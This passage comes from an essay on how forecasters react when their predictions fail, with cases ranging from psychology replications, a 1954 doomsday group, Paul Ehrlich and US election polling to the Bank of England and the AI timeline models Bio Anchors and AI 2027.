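McDiarmid also asked how strongly each person wanted the finding to be supported, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who wanted it more lowered their confidence further on average, apparently because they had started out more confident. Among people who started with the same confidence, each step up the scale left their final confidence about 2 points higher. A strong preference would therefore leave someone about 4 points more confident than no preference, a small difference compared with the average fall of 35 points. There was also at most slight evidence that people who believed in a finding rated a replication's quality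 lower after seeing an unwelcome result.

This is the best evidence against a strong version of the identity account. It concerns private belief, since the participants answered a questionnaire and had no public position to defend. But people who only want a finding to be true have much less at stake than people who earn a living from it. The researchers chose the findings, so few participants can have built careers on them. A finding is also more like a forecast than a method, and McDiarmid did not ask whether the psychologists who stopped believing a result still trusted the kind of experiment that produced it.

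### What they say in public

Researchers often keep doubts about their own work to themselves. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to describe findings of their own that they no longer trusted because of mistakes they had made, and published 13 statements. Their anonymous survey suggested that such losses of confidence are common among scientists but rarely become public. Because the respondents were volunteers, the survey can't show exactly how common these losses are.

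One of the statements came from Christopher Chabris, who had reported in 1992 that the right side of the brain matters more than the left when chess masters recognise positions. In the statement, he wrote that he had tried several rules for discarding unusual results and picked an uncommon one that supported his hypothesis. "These claims may be true, but not because of our experiment," he concluded. Chabris gave up the procedure and left the conclusion open, which is the reverse of the usual reaction to a failed forecast. He had also lost some faith in the experiment's technique of showing images to one side of the field of vision, and had permanently set aside the data from a related experiment. Readers of the article could not have known about his doubts until he wrote the statement.

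Public correction can also be quick. After a colleague pointed out a problem with the analysis in their published study of hormones and make-up, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine spent a couple of days checking, found that their key result no longer held up statistically and asked the journal to retract the article. They had made a definite error that anyone with the data could confirm, which is easier to admit than a general doubt about a method.

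Citations show more broadly what scientists do in public. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) examined four prominent findings in psychology that much larger studies had contradicted. One was that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in a way that makes them smile. The original experiment, with 92 participants, found a difference of 0.82 points in the ratings. Seventeen laboratories repeated it with 2,124 people and found a difference of 0.03.

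Across the four cases, favourable citations of the original studies fell only slightly, and most articles that cited an original did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half gave reasons for defending the original, and the rest kept relying on it without explaining why. Some of the reasons given may have been good, since a replication can be flawed too.

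Larger samples also show that failed replications have a small effect on citations. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which could have been chance. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence of any change. Both used the same large replication project, so their results are hardly independent. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the fall grew with time. Favourable citations probably fell by more, because some of the remaining citations were critical.

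Researchers may keep citing a failed finding because they don't know that it failed. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication. The original researchers probably do know, so Arslan (2019), in the blog post *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?*, checked how often they cited their own papers. Arslan found no significant difference between researchers whose work had replicated and those whose work had not. This fits the idea that people stand by their own work, but the evidence is weak because it covers only about a hundred papers and the count includes any citations in which the researchers discussed the failure.

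Scientists respond much faster to a retraction. Clancy's review *Does Science Self-Correct?* reports that they rapidly stop citing retracted articles and even cite similar articles less. No journal retracts a forecasting method, so its users have to decide for themselves when to stop using it.

Careers also influence which methods anyone challenges. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how research fields changed after a leading life scientist died early. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published more. Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6% in an earlier version of the paper. The outsiders drew on different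 earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

These measures of publishing can't show what anyone believed. The stars may have been right about most things, and their collaborators may have published less because they had lost a source of funding and ideas. But the study suggests that outsiders were reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader was alive, and the earlier version attributes this to intellectual and social barriers as well as a lack of resources. If forecasters behave the same way, a method could survive for years because few people want to publish against its best-known supporter. Its users might then take the lack of competing forecasts for agreement.

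## What a doomsday group, an ecologist, pollsters and a central bank did after failing

Unlike the people tested in most of the experiments on belief, forecasters who fail in public have a method of their own to defend. They also leave a record of what they admitted, what they blamed and what they did next.

### The flood of December 1954

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. She said extraterrestrials had warned her through automatic writing, in which an outside force supposedly guides the writer's hand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with several paid observers, and described what happened in their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

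Festinger and his colleagues expected the failed prophecy to make the group more fervent. In their theory, people who have given up a lot for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, find it painful to accept that the belief was false. Such people would keep the belief and look for converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas "cognitive dissonance."

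In the book's version, the group mostly avoided the press until the saucers failed to come. Early on 21 December, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members then contacted the newspapers to share it. Festinger and his colleagues reported that the committed believers kept their faith, and suggested that legal troubles had ended the movement.

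*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge almost all of this. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine that September and October, and Martin told an observer that her job until the flood was to gather in new followers. On Christmas Day, another observer saw no sign of recruiting. Kelly suggests that members had ignored reporters earlier because they were busy preparing to leave Earth, and talked to reporters afterwards because the newspapers were mocking the group.

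The psychologists also influenced the events they were studying. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened up and started writing what became the message about the cancelled flood. Nobody can know whether she would have written it if Riecken had stayed away.

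Kelly's evidence about recruiting and interference is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The evidence that members stopped believing is weaker. In 1955 a UFO magazine quoted Martin as saying that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", which Kelly counts as recanting. But Martin was denying that she had ever expected the rescue, which doesn't amount to admitting that the prediction failed. Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which would make the prophecy true after all. Kelly also cites the lack of any defense of the prophecy in the 24 books of Martin's later teachings. She evidently stopped promoting it, but she may still have believed it. Most of the ordinary followers remain anonymous.

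Martin also kept channelling messages. Decades later, under the name Sister Thedra, she was relaying them from Jesus and extraterrestrials to new followers. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because Festinger and his colleagues had made a claim about one prophecy, not about belief in aliens generally. That is a fair reply to them, but the messages were Martin's forecasting method, and she kept it after dropping the forecast. She did become more careful about dates, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, even with messages from space. Without dates, nobody could check whether her method had improved.

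### Who is left after a prophecy fails

In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed other groups whose prophecies had failed. He warned against relying on Martin's group, because a large share of its members were covert researchers, but he concluded that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy". Some groups said the event had happened on a spiritual plane or God was testing their faith. Others said somebody had miscalculated the date, which let them blame an input error and keep trusting the scripture or the prophet's gift.

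Kelly thinks Dawson counted too many groups as survivors. Dawson's list included Martin's group, which had dissolved, and a Canadian group that his own source described as defunct. An earlier review by J. Gordon Melton listed five groups as survivors. According to Kelly, two of them broke up at once, a third lost many members and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

Groups that survive are easier to find, so a review can overstate the share that do. Suppose 20 groups predict the end of the world and 5 of them survive. A researcher who finds 4 of the survivors but only 3 of the 15 groups that collapsed will report that 57% survived, when the true figure is 25%.

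Some groups survive failed predictions, though. The Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the apocalypse several times and still have millions of members, although Kelly cites two studies in which failed predictions reduced their recruiting. In another study, a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced.

A group can also look steadfast because its doubters have left. Suppose a group has ten members who are 90% sure of a prophecy, ten who are 60% sure and ten who are 30% sure, for an average of 60%. The prophecy fails, everyone's confidence drops by 20 percentage points, and anyone now less than 50% sure leaves. The ten who remain are 70% sure. An observer who compares the group before and after will conclude that it became more confident, even though every member became less confident.

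Accounts of the 1954 doomsday group may have overlooked people who doubted or left. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, where the Laugheads lived, and that only eight were heavily committed. It also describes people leaving as the saucers repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. A year after the book was published, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who had believed completely. Studies of how economists react to a failed model have the same problem, because economists who lost faith in the model may have stopped using it, and a survey of its current users will miss them.

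### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines did occur in the 1970s, but not on that scale. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, credits him for being so specific.

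Forty years later, Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly in *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that advances in farming such as the green revolution, which spread high-yield wheat and rice, had been more successful than he and Anne expected. A famine forecast depends mainly on how farmers, scientists and governments will respond to a shortage. If Ehrlich regularly underestimated that response, the fault was in his method, though his explanation makes it sound like an error in the inputs.

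Ehrlich also couldn't plead that his warning had helped to prevent the famines, because he had said that they would come whatever anyone did.

In 2009 the Ehrlichs defended the book in an essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They said that its scenarios were aids to thinking rather than predictions. That is fair to the scenarios, but not to the flat statement about the 1970s. They also wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it was "much too optimistic about the future", because it had missed or played down environmental dangers such as climate change. Those dangers may well be serious, but they don't explain why the forecast about food was wrong.

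Some of the same thinking appears in a formula that Ehrlich published with John Holdren in 1971:

I = P × A × T

Here I is the damage people do to the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is a factor for technology. The geographer Danny Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, objects that A is total consumption, C, divided by P, so population cancels out and leaves I = C × T. He concludes that the damage has nothing to do with population numbers. That goes too far, because more people usually consume more in total. The problem for a forecaster is that the formula doesn't help predict A or T, and the famine forecast had been wrong about technology.

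### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make natural resources cheaper, and in 1980 Ehrlich accepted his bet on the question. With two colleagues, Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay any increase in the metals' total inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. All five became cheaper. The environmental writer Donella Meadows reports that Ehrlich owed $576.07, so the metals had lost about 58% of their real value.

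"The bet doesn't mean anything," Ehrlich said, according to Meadows. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, how well things are going. He still expected the prices to rise eventually, but called that a minor point. Tetlock's experts used the same two belief-system defences, saying they were wrong only about the date or that forecasting was no real test. Ehrlich had accepted the terms and chosen the metals, so he could have objected in 1980 that the bet was meaningless.

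Ehrlich did have some bad luck. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, tracked the prices of the same five metals over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the decade from 1980 was among his 15 worst. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59%. Kiel and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the bet to argue against environmental regulation.

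But this doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. Most of the 98 periods overlap: a bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon would have won five of ten bets, and also a bet on the whole century. The figures also stop in 2007, during a boom in metal prices. If the world were steadily running out of metals, Ehrlich should have won nearly every long bet.

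*Better lucky than good*, a later paper, also examines whether Simon's win shows that innovation can offset scarcity. It treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something in the hope of buying it back for less. Whatever the win shows about innovation, the price of a metal such as tungsten is a poor indicator of whether people will starve.

The two men never agreed on a rematch. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* describes how Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995. Simon refused all of them because they were not about human well-being. He compared the offer to answering a prediction of better performances at the next Olympics with a bet on the condition of the track. Simon had a point, since air or soil can get worse while people live longer. But Ehrlich could have said much the same about the original bet, since metal prices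 don't measure famine. Because Simon refused the new bets, neither side got a result to learn from.

Ehrlich never gave up his general approach. In an interview at 90, reported in Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he said he would give parts of *The Population Bomb* "different emphasis". When critics mocked his appearance on the television show *60 Minutes*, he replied that his work was always peer-reviewed and had won nearly every scientific honour. "Sure I've made some mistakes, but no basic ones," he wrote, as quoted in Fox News' *Twitter eviscerates doomsday biologist who claims he's been mostly right*. Ehrlich had earned many of those honours for research on butterflies and plants, which gave him no particular record at predicting harvests.

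Ehrlich also faced few consequences for being wrong, apart from paying the $576.07. Demsas notes that India's government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making their ration cards conditional on sterilisation. Danny Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged such programmes and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Ehrlich died in March 2026. That November, the journal *PNAS* published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, and Demsas complained that a scientific journal should have examined the predictions seriously.

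### Pollsters who fixed one fault

American pollsters have been more willing to change. After they wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat in 1948, they began polling right up to the day before an election, according to *Polling Accuracy*, from their professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

In 2016 the national polls were close to Hillary Clinton's actual lead in the popular vote, but polls in several key states made her look too strong. A task force that AAPOR had already set up to evaluate that year's polls traced part of the error to education. Graduates were more likely than other people to answer polls and to vote for Clinton, and many state pollsters had not corrected for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the electorate.

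In a hypothetical state, graduates are 40% of voters, and 60% of them vote Democratic, compared with 42% of other voters. The Democrat gets 49.2% of the vote and loses by 1.6 points. If graduates make up 55% of a poll's sample, the unweighted result puts the Democrat at 51.9%, ahead by 3.8 points. Weighting graduates back down to 40% removes the whole error in this case.

But suppose the non-graduates who answer polls are unusual, and 46% of them vote Democratic instead of 42%. Weighting by education now gives the Democrat 51.6% and a lead of 3.2 points. It corrects the share of non-graduates in the sample, but not the difference between those who answer polls and other non-graduates.

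Many more pollsters weighted by education after 2016, but their polls were further off in 2020 than in 2016. The Week's *2020 polls badly understated support for GOP candidates, review finds* reports that a new AAPOR task force examined 2,858 presidential polls, which overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. Telephone and internet polls both understated Republican support, as did polls of contests in which Trump wasn't a candidate.

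AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2022) ruled out several explanations, including the failure to weight by education, but couldn't identify the cause from the available data. The Republicans who refused to take part may have differed from those who agreed, as in the invented state. This is hard to prove because pollsters have no interviews with the people who refused.

Although the miss was larger in 2020, the polls would probably have been even less accurate without education weighting. Pollsters had fixed a real fault, but a bigger one remained that they couldn't detect until the votes came in.

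AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) gives the average error across all offices for polls taken in the last two weeks of the campaign.

| Election | Average error in the margin | Party the polls overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points | Democrats |
| 2018 (midterm) | 0.1 points | Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.6 points | Democrats |
| 2022 (midterm) | 0.6 points | Republicans |
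| 2024 | 2.7 points | Democrats |

The polls missed in the same direction in all three presidential years. By itself this is weak evidence of a lasting fault, since three independent errors will fall on the same side one time in four. AAPOR notes that since the 1930s polls have underestimated each party about equally often. But the errors in the midterms were small, which suggests that pollsters have trouble reaching people who vote only in presidential elections. Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare* (2024) reports that Trump's campaign concentrated on such occasional voters, including young men. Voters who turn out for Trump usually support other Republicans too, which would explain why the 2020 polls made the same error in races he wasn't in.

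If that is right, accurate polls in the 2026 midterms would be only weak evidence that pollsters have solved the problem for 2028. The 2018 polls were almost perfect on average, but two years later pollsters had their worst presidential election in decades.

Pollsters changed their methods again after 2020. Many began weighting responses by how people said they had voted in the previous election, which can correct some of a Democratic tilt without explaining it, much as the port planner can add three years to every date. State polls then underestimated Trump's margin by 2.7 points in 2024, compared with 4.2 points in 2020, according to figures the Anchorage Daily News took from the website 538. AAPOR's *2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* calls 2024 "a good year for public polling". That is reasonable by the standard of recent elections, and the polls correctly showed a close race, but the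 2.7-point error was larger than Trump's winning margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan or Wisconsin.

Pollsters also have an excuse that they stated before the 2024 election, so readers could take it into account. After 2020, AAPOR warned that most polls "lack the precision necessary to predict the outcome of semi-close contests", according to Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*. That warning covers a poll that picks the wrong winner in a close race, but not an average of hundreds of polls that leans the same way in three presidential elections in a row.

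### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2%, and it relies on forecasts because a change in rates takes a year or more to have its full effect. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. Inflation reached 9% that month and 11.1% in October.

Russia had invaded Ukraine in between, and energy prices had soared. Forecasters can hardly be blamed for failing to predict a war, so part of the miss was an input error. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank also seriously underestimated the energy crisis's effect on inflation, and at first treated the rise as temporary. The Bank had probably relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people will keep expecting low inflation and so won't demand much higher wages or prices.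 That assumption was part of the method, and it would have misled the Bank even with the right energy prices.

Rerunning the old forecasts with the actual energy prices would show roughly how much of the error came from each source, as it did for the climate projections.

In July 2023 the Bank's governing body commissioned an outside review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) describes recent years as a "stress test" of the Bank's forecasting. According to Sumability's *Bernanke Report Finds Bank of England Forecasting Flawed*, a short summary of the review, he thought errors were probably inevitable in such unusual circumstances. But he also found that the Bank's accuracy had deteriorated significantly, its main model was faulty and its systems were out of date,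 so he still wanted the method changed.

Bernanke made 12 recommendations. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* sorts them into three aims: better data, software and models; more useful forecasts for the rate-setting committee; and clearer explanations to the public. When he gave evidence to a committee of MPs, the chair told him people had been surprised by how hard-hitting the review was. Bernanke replied that he had not expected to recommend so much, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament.

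Some economists wanted Bernanke to go further. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, said the review's diplomatic language exposed "deep-seated failings", and they identified a few more. The Economics Observatory also thought the review had left out important issues.

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out and said its recommendations set "a clear direction of travel". Aikman and Barwell (2024) note in *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's Forecast Process* that the Bank promised an update on its plans by the end of the year. In May 2025 the Bank published two alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. In November 2025 it began printing a statement from each member of the rate-setting committee. New models and software take longer,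 and outsiders can't easily judge how far that work has got.

If scenarios replace the Bank's fan charts entirely, the public will find it harder to tell whether its forecasts are calibrated. Bernanke wanted the Bank to drop the charts, which show a forecast as a band that widens further into the future. The band is supposed to contain the outcome about nine times in ten, so anyone can check old charts to see how often it did. A scenario usually comes without a probability, and if events turn out differently, the Bank can say that it was only an illustration. Scenarios may well explain a decision better, though, as Bernanke hoped.

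It is too early to know whether the forecasts have improved. The Bank forecasts up to three years ahead, so few of the forecasts it has made since the reforms can be fully checked yet, and their errors will be closely related because they cover the same months. The new forecasts will probably look better than those of 2021 even if the Bank's methods are no better, because shocks as large as the one in 2022 are rare. A fairer test would compare the Bank's forecasts with those of other forecasters, or with a simple rule, over the same period.

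### How the four cases compare

The pollsters and the Bank changed their methods far more than Martin or Ehrlich did. This may be because they have to publish new numbers regularly and answer to clients or Parliament when the numbers are wrong. Four famous cases can't establish that. The pollsters' experience in 2020 also shows that changing methods doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

| Forecaster | What they predicted | What they conceded | What they blamed | What changed | Later forecasts |
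|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | A flood on 21 December 1954 | Little; she denied expecting a physical rescue | Nothing; the group's goodness had stopped the flood | Avoided dates but kept the messages | Too vague to check |
| Ehrlich | Hundreds of millions starving in the 1970s | Some mistakes, "but no basic ones" | An unexpectedly successful green revolution | Emphasis, but not the basic approach | Lost the metals bet |
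| US pollsters | Clinton ahead in key states in 2016 | State polls were wrong | Too many graduates in the samples | Education weighting, then more changes after 2020 | Worse in 2020, better in 2024 |
| Bank of England | Inflation peaking at about 5% in 2022 | A need for outside review and reform | Mainly the war and energy prices | Scenarios and members' statements; work on models | Too early to tell |

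## AI timeline models after their forecasts missed

People who forecast when AI will reach some level of ability may wait decades to learn how far off they were, so for years they can check only their assumptions. Two of the best-known AI timeline models contained important mistakes, in opposite directions. Bio Anchors, from 2020, assumed slower progress than has occurred since. The model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, overestimated the pace of progress.

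### How Bio Anchors arrived at the 2050s

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, and described the report as a work in progress.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation developers would need to train such an AI. Nobody knew, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One starts from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. She combined the anchors' estimates in a weighted average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that she reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

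She then projected "effective compute", which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. AI becomes possible in the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. If the requirement is a trillion times what the best AI of 2020 needed, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀(g)

because a trillion is twelve factors of ten.

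Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Hadshar notes that, strictly, the model gives the probability that enough computation will be attainable by a certain year, which isn't quite the same as the probability that somebody will have built the AI by then.

### One wrong growth rate

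In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks the report's predicted date is about twenty years too late but accepts nearly everything else. He argues that more computation did drive progress and that the anchors were reasonable on average. The mistake was in the growth of effective compute, which Cotra expected to be 3.6-fold a year but was 10.7-fold according to Epoch's data.

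Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. The table shows the results of the formula above for different combinations of growth rates. The 2.8 figure for computation follows from her other two numbers.

| Assumptions | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Combined | Years to grow a trillionfold |
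|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Counting from 2020, that moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's full model is more complicated and gave a later date, so this calculation shows only how much the date depends on each rate.

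Alexander also cites John Crox's 2025 report card on a newer version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's version allows for AI speeding up AI research and originally pointed to 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, it points to 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes".

This resembles the climate researchers' test, in which an old model did well once it had the right inputs, but those researchers could compare the result with warming that had already happened. The year 2030 matches only what many forecasters now believe, and they believe it partly because they have watched the same growth rates. Crox's calculation also uses numbers that nobody had in 2020, so it can't count as a successful forecast. Cotra's date of 2052 hasn't failed yet, and it could still turn out to be a good guess if progress stalled next year.

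### Input error or method error

The case for an input error is that one number, the estimate of algorithmic progress, caused most of the forecast's miss, and Cotra had warned readers about it. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on the model's other three main components.

But choosing that number was part of her method. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought progress on a broader task might be slower, so she used a halving time of two to three years. In the simple sum, the paper's rate would have given 18 years rather than 22. Most of the remaining error arose because the paper measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had less room to improve than at the frontier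 of AI.

Cotra also used a single fixed rate for algorithmic progress, a rate she knew little about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the model overconfident and suggested a range of values that could change over time. He also guessed, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. Alexander agrees that ranges might have exposed the problem. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. This is an error in the method, because a better single estimate of the rate would still have understated the uncertainty.

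The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had noticed the same weak point. His main complaint, which Alexander rejects, was that the model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that computer chips would keep improving. But he also argued that such a complicated model could depend on just one or two numbers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) and called the whole approach a trick that never works. He argued that researchers keep looking for more efficient methods, so an estimate that assumes the current ones will usually be too high. He also doubted Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve. It implied that engineers could have matched the AI of 2021 using techniques from 2006 and about fifty times the computing power, which he found absurd.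 He was right about the direction of the error, years before the post-mortem.

Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that none has, and that progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable. Part of that smoothness comes from the definition of effective compute. If a new idea lets developers match an old result with a tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency, however original it was. So a defender can explain almost any surprise afterwards as faster algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky predicted that somebody in 2040 would say that everything had happened on trend, though nobody could say beforehand which trend it would be.

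An older forecast is harder to reconcile with the approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second. They reached that speed in 2008, within about two years of his forecast, but human-level AI still didn't arrive, so his hardware forecast can't explain the miss. Either human-level AI needed far more computation than he thought, or computation alone wasn't enough.

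Yudkowsky counts Moravec's forecast as one in a series of failures. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, review the same series of forecasts, which includes a prediction from about 2000 that AI would reach human level in the late 2020s. They find a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what other people at the time would probably have said. The disagreement can't be settled until human-level AI arrives or clearly fails to arrive.

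Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offered a more modest defence long before the post-mortem, so it wasn't an excuse made after a failure. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he described it as a tool for informing timelines. But a range that runs from around 2031 to past 2100 rules out very little, and it will still have started slightly too late if AI arrives in 2030.

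On balance, Bio Anchors put its central date too late mainly because of an input error. It also overstated the certainty of that date because of a flaw in its method. Finding that the growth rate was wrong restores some trust in the model's structure, but nobody has been able to test whether a trillionfold increase is the right requirement. Alexander isn't a neutral judge of this, since he helped write *AI 2027*, which also extends measured trends to a threshold.

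### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes vastly more capable than humans by the end of the year. The writers thought 2027 was plausible but mostly expected these events later. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts was 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031.

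They supported the story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Its simpler version uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a programmer 15 minutes, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. The model extrapolates the time horizon's growth to estimate when it will reach the level the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need.

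In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. One target was a curve to which the model gave 45% of the weight, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T / (1 − d)

With the model's typical values of 4.5 months and 0.9, this is 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal thought this absurd and complained that little evidence supported the choice of curve. Many other curves fitted METR's data about as well, and their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

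The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that an AI with a much shorter time horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where each doubling takes longer, so anyone who changes the starting point should also change the doubling time. This answers the objection about nanoseconds but not the one about evidence, because the date still depends heavily on d. When Lifland estimated d from his own sense of how much harder longer coding tasks are, one comparison gave 0.93 instead of 0.9, which changes the formula's result from 45 months to 64.

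The group used a curve of this kind because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. But this doesn't establish when the speedup starts, and the speedup may not matter until long after AI has taken over coding.

### What the team conceded

In its reply, the group admitted errors but denied that they made the model bad. titotal had found a coding mistake that shifted the forecast by about nine months. Fixing it, together with other corrections, many from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group agreed that it had underdeveloped its case for accelerating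 growth, but then decided that it should have given that kind of growth more weight.

The AI Futures Project says of the correction that "this sort of thing is normal" and that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". But the forecast wait, counted from publication, had roughly doubled from 28 months to 55, which gave readers who had taken the original figures seriously reason to trust the next set less. A flawed model may still beat intuition, as Lifland argues, but only if people treat its output as a rough guess. Lifland did so himself. Before anyone found the errors, he had put his own median at 2030, later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he didn't know about.

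The group then built a new model, which Kokotajlo and colleagues released at the end of December 2025. With Lifland's numbers, it put the superhuman coder about five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. They broke down the change:

- about two years came from a smaller effect of AI on the speed of AI research
- about one year came from counting the computation that experiments use
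- about one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year came from other revised estimates, partly because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected

The change of method, a new treatment of research and experiments, accounts for about three of the five years. The old model had rested on an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never become harder to find. Apart from that assumption, half of the team's error about the speed of research before the superhuman coder came from the coding mistake that titotal had found.

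Kokotajlo and colleagues write that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Most of Tetlock's experts, by contrast, blamed events. Kokotajlo also said that the new results clashed with his intuition, but that he mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

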